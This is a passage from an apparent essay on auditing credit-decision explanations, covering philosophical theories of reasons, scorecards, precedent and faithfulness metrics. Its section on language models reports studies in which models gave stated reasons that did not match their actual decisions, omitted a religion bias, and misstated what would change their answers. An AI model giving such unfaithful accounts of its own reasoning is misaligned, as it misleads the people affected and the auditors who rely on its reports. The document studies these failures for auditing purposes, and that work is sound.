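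At the lender, low savings double the effect of a new job from 7 points to 14, while arrears reverse it to −10. An auditor who finds that a factor's effect varies should check whether only its size changes. If so, the lender can keep its general statement and leave out the number. If the effect can disappear or reverse, the statement is false for some of the people who receive it.

### Does context defeat every rule?

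*Particularism* about reasons goes further than holism, claiming that reasons depend on context in so many ways that no finite set of principles could capture them all. Dancy thinks the case for holism leads to particularism, but many philosophers accept holism and reject particularism.

Their main reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), is that the variation may itself follow a rule. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. This view is holist but still contains a principle. The lender's scoring of a new job also follows a rule. A new job adds 7 points, or 14 if savings are low, unless the applicant has arrears, in which case it takes off 10.

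Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". That may be a serious worry in ethics, but it has little force against a computer system. The lender's program turns features into a risk estimate in the same way every time, so the program is itself a finite rule. But this doesn't help Ana much. Philosophers on both sides agree that a complete list matching facts to verdicts would not count as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. A printout of every possible file with its risk has the same defects. An auditor needs to know whether there is a rule that is short enough to state and still explains why facts matter.

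Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, argues that particularists have no coherent idea of a reason. Particularists hold that a fact's force varies with context, and that no finite formula leads from the reasons present to the overall verdict. Berker compares this with a universe in which the pull of one particle on another depends on where all the other particles are, and in which no formula combines the pulls into a total. Nobody could explain what a single pull was in such a universe. It could not be the way the particle would move if nothing else acted on it, because the pull might then be different. It could not be whatever changes when the pull disappears, because the other pulls might change too. And it could not be a share of the total, because the pulls need not add up. If particularists accepted a finite formula, they would have a coherent idea of a reason but would be committed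 to exceptionless principles. Lechler, in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?* (2012), defends particularists, and reads Dancy as more willing to let reasons add up than Berker takes him to be.

Ana's case is a mild form of Berker's puzzle. By itself, a new job would raise an applicant's risk by 7 points, but removing it from Ana's file raises her risk by 10. Part of that increase comes from her arrears, which add 6 points with the new job and 30 without it. The −10 is therefore the difference in risk between two complete files, not a force that belongs to the new job alone. The difference is exact because the lender uses a fixed formula.

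Joshua Gert is less sympathetic to holism. He measures a reason's strength by the opposing reasons it can overcome, so a stronger reason can overcome everything a weaker one can, and more. Ranking reasons this way is hard unless their strength stays much the same from case to case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gert thinks such commonsense features of reasons lead to *atomism*, the view that a reason has the same direction and strength everywhere.

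Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (2002) discusses a position between the two called *weak particularism*, the view that some considerations count in favor in some cases and against in others, while other considerations always count the same way. Berker notes that even Dancy has conceded that a "privileged few" reasons may be insensitive to context, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. The lender fits this view well, because two of its facts always count against an applicant and the third can count either way.

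In a later handbook chapter, Cullity suggests where to look for the fixed reasons. If his wife goes into labour, he has a reason to take her to hospital, but only because the hospital is a safe place to give birth. If it were unsafe, her labour would be no reason to go there. Her labour is a *derivative* reason, one that gets its force from some further fact. Derivative reasons obviously vary with context, but the reasons they derive from may not. A new job is also a derivative reason. The lender cares whether the applicant will go on earning enough to repay, and a new job can suggest that they will in one file and that they won't in another.

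Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, tries to combine holism with ordinary addition. Each reason has a *default weight*, and conditions and modifiers adjust these weights to the context before they are added. Suppose that helping Bert alone or Ernie alone would provide 10 units of reason, but helping both would provide only 18. Tucker can say that each benefit weighs less when the other is also present, and that the reduced weights still add up to 18.

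Different adjusted weights can have the same total, which is a problem for an auditor. An applicant with arrears and a new job has a risk of 16%, 11 points above that of someone with neither. The lender could say that her arrears added 21 points and her new job took off 10. It could also say that her new job added 7 points, and that her arrears added only 4 because her job is new. Both accounts match the table. Tucker proposes to find default weights by working back from correct verdicts, but an auditor cannot use the lender's verdicts to choose between these two accounts. If the lender wants to publish weights, it should say in what order it adds the facts.

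### A higher probability in which group?

The same difficulty arises in statistics, even without a philosophical account of reasons. Overall, the lender refuses people with a new job more often than everyone else (42% against 18%). Among people with arrears, however, it refuses those with a new job less often than those without one (46% against 100%).

The risk of default follows the same pattern. It averages 19% for people with a new job and 11% for the rest, but among people with arrears it is 22% with a new job and 33% without. The overall comparison is misleading partly because the two groups differ in other ways. Of the people with a new job, 39% also have arrears, compared with 18% of the others, so some of the risk that seems to come with new jobs really comes with arrears. (In the extreme case, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, an association reverses in every subgroup.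 Here it reverses only among people with arrears.)

The philosopher Carl Hempel recognised in the 1960s that this creates a problem for explanations that rely on probabilities. Suppose a patient with a streptococcal infection takes penicillin and recovers. The penicillin seems to explain the recovery, because most patients who take it recover. But if the patient's strain was resistant to penicillin, recovery was unlikely. Both statistics are true, but they support opposite expectations about the same patient. Hempel therefore required an explanation to place the patient in a class so specific that no further known fact would change the probability.

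Ana belongs to the class of people with a new job, 42% of whom the lender refuses, and to the class of people with arrears, 72% of whom it refuses. Neither class is specific enough to meet Hempel's requirement, since adding low savings to either raises the refusal rate to 100%. The lender always treats identical files identically, so any class that meets the requirement has a refusal rate of 0% or 100%. An explanation that uses such a class therefore gives a sufficient ground, not a factor. Real defaults are different, because Ana's risk of default is still 30% after the lender has used everything it knows.

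Any factor claim that uses a refusal rate therefore depends on a choice of group, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. The lender's three features give each factor four contexts. With 20 yes/no features, the other 19 can combine in 2¹⁹ ways, so each factor has 524,288 contexts and could have a different effect in every one. A lender with records of 100,000 borrowers would have nobody in at least four-fifths of those contexts. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) raise a related concern about Dancy's ethics, that radical holism without principles allows an enormous range of considerations to be reasons. An applicant has the same worry about a lender that can cite any fact as counting for or against a loan.

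### Giving every fact a fixed number of points

A lender can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler system. An *additive scorecard* assigns each fact a fixed number of points, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is too high. Each factor then always moves the total in the same direction by the same amount, and the lender can print both. The auditor can also work out every sufficient ground from the points.

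No scorecard that gives each of the three facts a fixed number of points can reproduce the invented lender's decisions. The lender refuses people with arrears alone and approves people with arrears and a new job, so a new job would have to reduce the total. But it approves people with low savings alone and refuses people with low savings and a new job, so a new job would also have to increase the total. The same is true of the scorecards lenders usually fit by logistic regression, which use a different scale but still add up points and compare the total with a threshold.

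To use a scorecard, the lender has to change some decisions, and the cost depends on how it weighs defaults against lost customers. Suppose it chose its 20% threshold because a loan with that risk of default breaks even, which means one default loses as much as four repaid loans earn. For every 1,000 applicants, its present rule approves 740 and makes a net profit equal to the profit on 437 repaid loans. The last column also uses the profit on one repaid loan as its unit.

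| Change to the present rule | Applicants affected | Expected result | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve people with arrears only | 60 | 16 more defaults, 44 more repaid loans | 18 |
| Refuse people with arrears and a new job | 70 | 11 fewer defaults, 59 fewer repaid loans | 14 |
| Approve people with a new job and low savings | 80 | 19 more defaults, 61 more repaid loans | 16 |
| Use the scorecard that fits the eight risks best | 150 | 8 more defaults, 2 more repaid loans | 30 |

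Any one of the first three changes makes a scorecard possible. For example, a scorecard could give 2 points for low savings and 1 each for a new job and arrears, and refuse anyone with 3 or more. This would approve the people with arrears only and leave every other decision as it was.

The last row is for a scorecard fitted to the estimated risks by least squares, with each combination weighted by its number of applicants. It starts from a risk of 5.3% and adds 9.7 points for low savings, 3.4 for a new job and 15.8 for arrears. This scorecard changes more than twice as many decisions as necessary and loses about 7% of the profit, compared with 3% or 4% for the others. A lender that wants short rules should choose them for the decisions they produce as well as for how well they fit the risks.

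Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to this cost because plain accuracy gives a default and a lost customer equal weight. A decision counts as correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The present rule is correct for 76% of applicants, and approving everybody would be correct for 86%. Approving people with only arrears against them would raise the present rule's accuracy to 79%, while refusing those with arrears and a new job would lower it to 71%, although the second change costs the lender less.

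Scorecards can also count the same thing twice. In *The Weight of Reasons*, Tucker discusses a shopper who likes red things and finds one that is bright red. "It is red" and "it is bright red" are both reasons to buy it, but together they don't give twice as much reason, because being bright red already includes being red. A scorecard with separate points for "arrears in the past year" and "arrears in the past five years" may count one missed payment against an applicant twice. The auditor should check for overlapping features before accepting the points as a fair account of what counted.

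### Letting each fact push only one way

A monotone rule is less strict than a scorecard, because each feature must always change the risk in the same direction but the size of the change may vary. Low savings already meets this condition, since in the present estimates it always raises the risk, by 5 to 14 points. The lender could keep that variation and change only how it treats new jobs.

If a new job may only count against applicants, the lender cannot keep refusing people with arrears alone while approving people with arrears and a new job. It could approve the 60 people with arrears alone, which would add about 16 expected defaults. Low savings would then be part of every ground for refusal, so a letter to any refused applicant could truthfully cite low savings. If it instead refused the 70 people with arrears and a new job, it would turn away about 59 who would have repaid. Arrears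 would then be a sufficient ground for refusal, and Ana could no longer get a loan by building up her savings.

The usual way of fitting a monotone model leads to the harsher result. When the data break the required order, the fit pools the conflicting groups and assigns them all their average risk. People with arrears alone and people with arrears and a new job would both get a risk of 20.6%, just above the threshold, so the lender would refuse them all. This costs the lender less than the alternative, but much of the burden falls on applicants who would have repaid and are refused for the sake of a tidier rule.

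There is a good argument for the constraint when the reversal may not be real. Suppose the lender had lent to all 1,000 applicants, and a third of those with arrears and an old job defaulted, compared with 22% of those with arrears and a new job. Even if a new job made no difference to people with arrears, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The same gap among 10,000 borrowers would be very unlikely to appear by chance. The auditor should ask how much evidence the lender has for a reversal before criticising the lender for keeping or removing it.

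A letter based on a monotone model can also describe the system accurately but mislead the reader about actual default risk. After pooling, Ana's estimate would be 35% with or without a new job. If the reversal is real, though, people like her would still default less often when they had a new job. The lender's rule would be easier to state because the model no longer used that difference.

### Stating the rule with its exceptions

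The lender can keep all its decisions if it is willing to state a longer rule. The philosopher John Horty based his theory of reasons on *default logic*, a branch of logic for rules that hold unless something overrides them. In a standard example, one rule says that birds fly, and another says that penguins, which are birds, don't. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, because both rules then apply and the penguin rule has priority.

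On Horty's account, a reason is the "if" part of a default rule that applies to the case. The rule's conclusion holds unless a higher-priority rule supports the opposite conclusion or another rule removes the default from consideration. A fact can therefore vary in force from case to case while the rules stay the same, which makes the account holist without being particularist.

Four default rules reproduce every decision the invented lender makes. Each takes priority over those above it.

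1. Approve the applicant.
2. If she has arrears, refuse her.
3. If she has arrears and a new job, approve her.
4. If she has a new job and low savings, refuse her.

All four rules apply to Ana, and the last one determines the outcome of her case. An applicant with arrears, a new job and adequate savings gets a loan under the third rule. Using the list doesn't reduce the lender's profit, and an employee could apply it by hand.

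It has other drawbacks. The rules have an order of priority but no sizes, so Ana cannot learn from them how close she came to approval. The order also needs a justification. The rule about penguins beats the rule about birds because it is more specific, but neither of the lender's last two rules is more specific than the other, and the only ground for ranking them is that Ana's risk is 30%. With 20 features, the list could also become very long, since in the worst case almost every combination needs its own exception. Cullity observes that philosophers have shown the approach to be coherent but have done little to work out a detailed theory of which reasons hold by default.

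For an audit, a rule must state its exceptions. Some philosophers defend principles that hold only in "normal" or "privileged" conditions, and these may be the best that ethics can offer. For instance, the usual objection to lying doesn't apply in a game that involves bluffing. But a lender that writes "a new job normally counts against an applicant" can call any counterexample abnormal. At this lender, 39% of people with a new job have arrears, so the exception is not rare. "A new job counts against an applicant unless she has arrears" is just as easy to read, and the auditor can test it.

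### Arguing from past decisions

Common-law courts work without a complete list of rules and decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, objects to theories that treat each past decision as laying down a strict rule, because they ignore *distinguishing*. A judge distinguishes an earlier case by declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Rigoni argues that theories built on reasons, such as those of Horty and Grant Lamond, explain this practice better.

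Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have worked with a similar idea since the 1980s, when Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, a program that argued about trade secrets by comparing cases. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley later built to teach law students, described each case by a list of factors, each of which always favours the same side. For example, an agreement not to disclose the secret favours the company that owns it, but if the owner has told outsiders, that favours the company accused of taking it.

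Horty's *reason model* shows how decisions described in this way can bind later ones. When a court decides for one side, it gives a reason made up of factors that favour that side. This ranks the reason above all the opposing factors in that case, taken together. A later court may reach any decision that doesn't reverse a ranking already made. It can distinguish the old case if the new one contains an opposing factor that the old one lacked.

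A lender could treat its past decisions in the same way, and an auditor could check whether they are consistent. Suppose the lender approves an applicant who has arrears and a new job, and gives "adequate savings" as its reason. It has then ranked adequate savings above arrears. If it refuses the next applicant, who has arrears, adequate savings and a long-held job, it contradicts that ranking unless it counts the long-held job against her. It could have avoided the contradiction by giving "adequate savings and a new job" as its reason for the approval. A more broadly stated reason therefore binds the lender in more later cases, which is the commitment to generality that Schauer described.

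The method breaks down when a factor has no fixed side. Suppose the lender classes a new job as favouring refusal. It approves people with arrears and a new job, so it should also approve people with arrears alone, who have less against them, but it refuses them. Suppose instead that it classes a new job as favouring approval. It approves people with low savings alone, so it should also approve people with low savings and a new job, but it refuses them too. The conflicting groups make up 13% of applicants under the first classification and 23% under the second. These percentages are a useful measure of how badly a set of decisions fits a proposed list of factors. However, a lender with hundreds of features could reduce them by finding some difference between any two applicants, and critics of reasoning by analogy complain that judges can do the same with cases. Rigoni answers that a difference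 distinguishes two cases only if it is a reason for the other side. The lender should therefore list its factors and their sides before it looks for differences.

### Splitting a fact that changes sides

The same feature causes problems for all four remedies, so it may be better to change the feature. Some atomists in ethics make a similar move, saying that a reason whose force seems to depend on context is really only part of a larger reason, which includes the context and never varies in force. The lender could replace "new job" with two features: "new job without arrears", which always counts against an applicant, and "new job with arrears", which always counts in her favour.

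A scorecard can now reproduce all of the lender's decisions. It could add 2 points for low savings, 3 for arrears and 1 for a new job without arrears, and subtract 1 for a new job with arrears. The lender would refuse anyone with 3 points or more. Each feature always counts towards refusal or always counts against it, and the past decisions no longer contradict each other when the lender treats them as precedents. Lenders do something similar when they use separate scorecards for different groups of applicants.

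The split works here because only one fact, "new job", can count for or against an applicant, and one other fact determines which. If that depended on ten other yes-or-no facts, the lender might need up to 1,024 versions of "new job", and hardly any two applicants would share one. In ethics, critics of the larger reasons also object that the more context a reason includes, the less often the same reason recurs.

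A better split would be based on the explanation for the reversal. Arrears are only a sign that an applicant fell behind while she was out of work. If the lender asked about unemployment directly, it could record "new job after unemployment" and "new job after steady work" as separate features. If an applicant with arrears had moved from one steady job to another, her new job would then no longer count in her favour as if it had restored lost wages. The lender would have to collect this extra fact and check against its repayment records that each new feature always counts in the same direction.

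## Checking the reasons given across many decisions

The tests so far work only if the auditor can run the lender's system on any file she likes, and often she can't. A regulator may receive only a batch of past applications, and a consumer group may have only the letters its members send in. For each person, the auditor sees the recorded facts, the decision and the stated reason. That can be enough to expose a false reason, because a lender that names a sufficient ground commits itself to the same decision in every case where that ground holds.

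### Looking for the same reason with the opposite decision

The auditor can work through such a batch in five steps.

1. Collect approvals as well as refusals. Lenders usually give reasons only to people they refuse, so a pile of letters contains no exceptions, however bad the reasons are.
2. Note the date of each decision and whether anyone overrode the system. A lender that changed its model in June may have treated identical applicants differently without giving either of them a false reason.
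3. Group the cases by stated reason. Set aside reasons too vague to check, such as "weak finances", and report how many there were.
4. For each reason, find everyone it applies to, including people who received a different reason or none, and look for the opposite decision.
5. Where the letters list factors, check whether each factor keeps the same direction and weight from one letter to the next.

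Suppose the invented lender writes to all 180 refused applicants with arrears that it refused them because of their arrears, and to the other 80 refused applicants that the reason was a new job and low savings. An auditor who reads only these letters will find nothing wrong. But the lender also approved 70 applicants with arrears, so arrears are not a sufficient ground for refusal. The auditor could discover this without reading the whole file. Since the lender approves 28% of applicants with arrears, a random sample of ten of their files would include at least one approval about 96% of the time.

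The same 70 approvals are consistent with the arrears being a factor. Each of these applicants has a new job, adequate savings and an estimated risk of 16%, which would have been 12% without the arrears. The arrears counted against them too, but not enough to prevent approval.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures for this kind of check. *Consistency* is the chance that another person who received the same reason got the same decision. *Sufficiency* is the chance that another person to whom the reason applies got the same decision, whatever reason that person received. In the paper's example, a program labels a photograph "savannah" and gives as its reason that the photograph contains a zebra. An auditor would measure consistency on the other photographs for which the program gave that reason, and sufficiency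 on all the other photographs that contain a zebra, including any for which the program's reason was a baobab tree.

| Stated reason | People who received it | Consistency | People it applies to | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 180 | 100% | 250 | 72% |
| New job and low savings | 80 | 100% | 140 | 100% |

Sufficiency is the precision of the reason, measured on past cases. The consistency column is perfect only because the lender gives no reasons to the people it approves. Consistency and sufficiency also differ in real data. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Anchors gave the same reason for 2,364 people, all of whom got the same prediction. But that reason applied to 7,438 people, and the model made the opposite prediction for 389 of them.

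### What a lender must add before a factor claim can fail

No pattern of approvals and refusals could disprove the statement "Your arrears counted against you." To make it testable, the lender has to specify what the arrears raised, compared with whom, and for which applicants. For example, it could write, "Among applicants who are alike in every other recorded fact, arrears never lower the estimated risk."

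Two otherwise identical applicants would refute that claim if the one with arrears got a loan and the one without arrears did not. The invented lender's file contains no such pair. The same claim about new jobs is false, because the lender refused 60 people who had only arrears and approved 70 who had arrears and a new job.

An auditor cannot test a claim about the size of a factor's effect from decisions alone. Suppose the lender adds that arrears always raise the estimated risk by at least 5 points. This is false for applicants whose only other feature is a new job, since arrears raise their risk by only 4 points. But the lender approves these applicants with or without arrears, so the auditor can discover the error only if she has the estimated risks.

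She can also use the estimates to check the weights in the letters. A factor's weight can legitimately vary between applicants, since low savings add anywhere from 5 to 14 points at this lender. But two people with identical files should receive identical lists if the lender used the same model and comparison case for both. If the lender prints a Shapley value for every feature, the values must also add up to the difference between the applicant's estimate and the comparison case's estimate.

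Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this property gives SHAP perfect consistency, because two people with the same full list must have the same score and so the same decision. A lender can avoid the check by printing only the top two factors. A correct total shows only that the arithmetic is right, because a lender could invent numbers that add up.

### How many cases the auditor needs

To estimate either measure from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues take each case in turn, find the other cases that match its reason, and record what share of them got the same decision. The average of these shares is the estimate. A case with no match counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error is at most

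4/n + [ Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) ]²

Here n is the number of cases, p(π) is the share of people who receive reason π, and q(π) is the share whose cases match it. The second term covers reasons too rare to have appeared twice. If a lender uses only a few common reasons, that term is close to zero, and the typical error with 1,600 cases is at most 5 percentage points.

Checking rare reasons takes far more data. In one experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees to explain the trees' own predictions, so the true score was always 100%. For a tree with 2,048 possible reasons, the estimated score took 4,300 cases to reach 90%. In another experiment, they explained a model's rating of each film review by highlighting every word in the review. No two reviews were the same, so the estimated score was zero, although the true score was again 100%. They prove that when every reason is unique,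 no finite sample can distinguish a perfect set of reasons from one that is right half the time. An auditor who gets a very low score should therefore check how many reasons had any match before calling them false.

Merging similar reasons can help. On the same income data, rounding the SHAP values coarsely raised their estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. But people whose rounded lists match may have different exact lists, so the auditor is testing the rounded reasons and should report them as rounded.

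In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much data an auditor needs when each reason holds only for people similar to the person who received it. In their setting, an explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the system's decisions inside it. An anchor is an explanation of this kind. Its region is everyone who meets its conditions, and its rule is that they all get the same decision. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and cannot ask for more. She wants to know the share of bad explanations, meaning those whose rule is wrong for more than a fraction γ of the people in their region.

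The answer depends mainly on λ, the smallest coverage of any explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there is a system with explanations on which it gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases is roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that works. It divides the cases into two groups and tests the explanations from one group on the people in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

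1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the margin of error the auditor allows on γ and ε₂ is the margin she allows on the final share. When coverage is small, halving it roughly doubles the data she needs.

Coverage can shrink very fast as the number of features grows. If yes/no features are independent and evenly split, a reason with 10 conditions covers one person in 1,024, and a reason with 20 covers about one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a more extreme example with numerical features and a curved decision boundary. For some people, any explanation with a straight boundary is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

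They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations like these from decisions and reasons alone. That seems right for very narrow reasons, but many refusal letters cite broad ones. A quarter of the invented lender's applicants have arrears, and the auditor needed about ten of their files. The bounds also concern the share of *all* explanations that are bad, but one exception is enough to refute a claimed ground. The greater worry is that a lender can protect its reasons by narrowing them. An auditor should therefore list the reasons that too few people share to check, and not count them as having passed.

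### When the stated reason did not drive the decision

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but says it is because of their shoes. A company can likewise decide by one rule and explain the decision by another that gives the same result for that person. They prove that someone who sees only her own decision and explanation cannot detect this. But if the bouncer turns one person away for wearing white shoes and then admits another who is wearing them, white shoes were not a sufficient ground for refusal. He could still reply that the shoes were only a factor against the first person, unless he had already said that white shoes were enough to refuse anyone.

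A tester who can submit applications can use a stronger method, sending pairs that differ only in a sensitive characteristic. Le Merrer and Trédan tried this with neural networks trained on German credit data. Replacing an applicant's employment, age, foreign status, and sex and personal status with someone else's changed 4.25% of decisions. At that rate, a tester needs about 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a change. Replacing only sex and personal status changed 0.27% of decisions, which raises the number to about 1,700. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which are the numbers for a 99.9% chance.) The company may also limit how many applications the tester can submit.

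A lender that expects complaints can mislead people without making anything up, by choosing whichever explanation of a decision is hardest to dispute. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four standard explanation methods to the same prediction about one person and got different answers about which features mattered most. For a typical model of the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

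Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the system should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination. This is good advice for finding out whether the decisions are fair, but to find out whether Ana's letter was true, she has to test the letter. They also argue that a complex model has no unique "true reason" for a decision, so even someone with the source code and training data could not identify the one correct explanation. That is a fair objection to an unqualified "because", but it does not apply to "With adequate savings, your estimate would have been 16%", which is either true or false.

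To test such a statement, an auditor benefits most from permission to run altered files through the exact version of the system that made the decision. If the lender refuses, the next best thing is the estimated risk for every past case. Source code also lets the auditor check that the explanation software works properly and uses the comparison case the lender named.

### Language models that write their own reasons

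*The Case Against Explainability* argues that people who have to justify a decision take more care over it, partly because their reputation is at stake. But a program that explains a credit model's output afterwards does not improve that output. A language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding might seem closer to the human case, and organisations can use one to produce both the decision and the letter explaining it. An auditor can test whether the model's stated reasons match its decisions.

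The usual test is to show someone the model's decision and stated reason, ask them to predict its decision in a slightly altered case, and then run that case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment and moral dilemmas, most of them drawn from real records, with at most two features different in each pair. Five other language models made the predictions, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

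gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 30%, because the error rate falls by 6 of its 20 percentage points. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations were informative but left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not clearly better.

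Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that an unrelated model had written for the same answer, which lowered the gain by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They take this difference as evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. Because the difference is small, it also means that most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply without access to how the first one had decided.

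Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle applied equally to both cases, so the second decision shows that it was not a sufficient ground.

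*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models predicted a model's answers to altered yes/no questions. Both predicted better when they could read the model's explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which could guess more of the answers without the explanation. The model's step-by-step reasoning was no more helpful than a justification it wrote after answering, which gives little support to the hope that reasons written before a decision are more reliable.

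Some apparent contradictions arise by chance, because a language model may decide the same file differently on two occasions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore criticizes tests that treat a single run as conclusive. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach a gain of only 78% for one of their models, because the model's answers varied. The model's explanations achieved a gain of 36%, so chance accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. An auditor should run the unaltered file several times before changing anything in it.

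Other experiments test for facts that affect decisions but do not appear in the reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested facts that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the fact and one without. The researchers counted the pairs in which the decision changed. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so a clear imbalance shows that the fact had an influence. They classed the fact as unstated if the tested model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

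On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when it refused one application, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved the otherwise identical one. "Insurmountable" implies that the ratio was a sufficient ground for refusal, which it was not, since the model approved the other application despite the same ratio. If the model had written only that the ratio counted against the applicant, both explanations could have been true, but both would still have left out the fact that changed the decision. An auditor is unlikely to find an effect of this size by reading letters, and needs a large set of matched pairs.

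Models also have trouble stating what would have changed their decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four features. They ran every possible combination of features, so they knew which changes would reverse each decision. When asked for any change that would reverse a decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the share of answers that worked on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Random variation does not explain the failures, because in a check on one model, 91% of the changes that had failed also failed under all 50 rewordings of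 the task. An applicant given one of these failed answers could make the change it named and still be refused.

Giving a model explicit rules does not ensure that it follows them. In the clinical-trial study described earlier, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the systems that decide directly performed almost the same whether or not their instructions included the policy on missing information. They reached the decision the policy required in 63% to 70% of cases without it and in 65% to 68% with it.

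To find out why a model made a particular decision, an auditor can change the file and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers gave two misleadingly named parameters neutral names, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which strongly suggests that the original names had caused it.

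They also tested whether looking inside a model could replace such reruns. A language model predicted whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, with or without help from three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The tools often detected both the relevant detail and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the link between them. An auditor who must choose between inspecting the internal activity of a lender's language model and rerunning altered applications should choose the reruns.

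## Deciding whether a failed test should overturn the decision

If "because of low savings" meant that low savings were sufficient grounds for refusal, the lender's letter to Ana was false. That error alone does not get her the loan, because her estimated risk is still 30%, above the 20% limit. The lender could correct the letter and still refuse her. To get the refusal reversed, she has to show that the decision itself was wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence could show that.

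### Three decisions and four levels

They compare three decisions about the same person.

| Decision | The lender refuses if |
|---|---|
| Correct in fact ("normatively correct") | she would default |
| Warranted by her features ("epistemically correct") | ρ(x) > t |
| Actual | r(x′) > t |

As before, r is the model's estimate of the risk and t is the threshold. Her true features are x, the features in her file are x′, and ρ is the true risk of default among people with given features. The actual decision can therefore differ from the warranted one because the model is wrong, the file is wrong, or both are.

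From these definitions come four levels at which someone can contest a decision, with the strongest ground for reversal at the top.

| Level | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact, as when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true features warrant |
| Somewhere contestability | The system's decision is unwarranted for some file close to hers |
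| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some file close to hers |

If an applicant's file is accurate, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. Normative contestability implies none of the others. Suppose all the invented lender's estimates are exactly right. It refuses 260 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom about 77 would default and 183 would have repaid. Those 183 refusals are wrong in fact, but all 260 are warranted. Ana would probably have repaid, since 70% of people like her do, but she cannot prove it in advance, and the lender accepted such mistakes when it set its threshold. In practice, then, most applicants have to argue that their features warranted a different decision.

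### Why an error nearby is not enough

People often judge a decision by rules of thumb, such as "similar applicants should get the same answer". An explanation of the system's behaviour may conflict with such a rule. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even when the rule is correct, the conflict proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. They prove a theorem for each of three kinds of rule, and use an artificial lender to show that the conflict proves nothing stronger.

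Each of this lender's applicants has one feature, which equals their true probability of repaying. The lender should approve applicants above 0.5, but its faulty model approves only those between 0.25 and 0.75. "Near" means within 0.1.

Theorem 1 concerns *continuity*, the rule that people with very similar features should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation provides a similar file with the opposite decision, so if the rule holds for that pair, one of the two decisions is wrong. It need not be the applicant's. The artificial model refuses someone at 0.2 and approves someone at 0.26. The lender should refuse both, so the mistake is the approval. (The paper puts the neighbour at 0.25, but by its own definition the model refuses there.)

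Theorem 2 concerns *monotonicity*, the rule that a feature should push the probability only one way. Suppose LIME's straight-line formula gives the feature a weight w with the wrong sign. The model must then be inaccurate somewhere nearby, provided that LIME varies the features independently and the formula fits well enough:

average squared gap between formula and model < variance of w × feature

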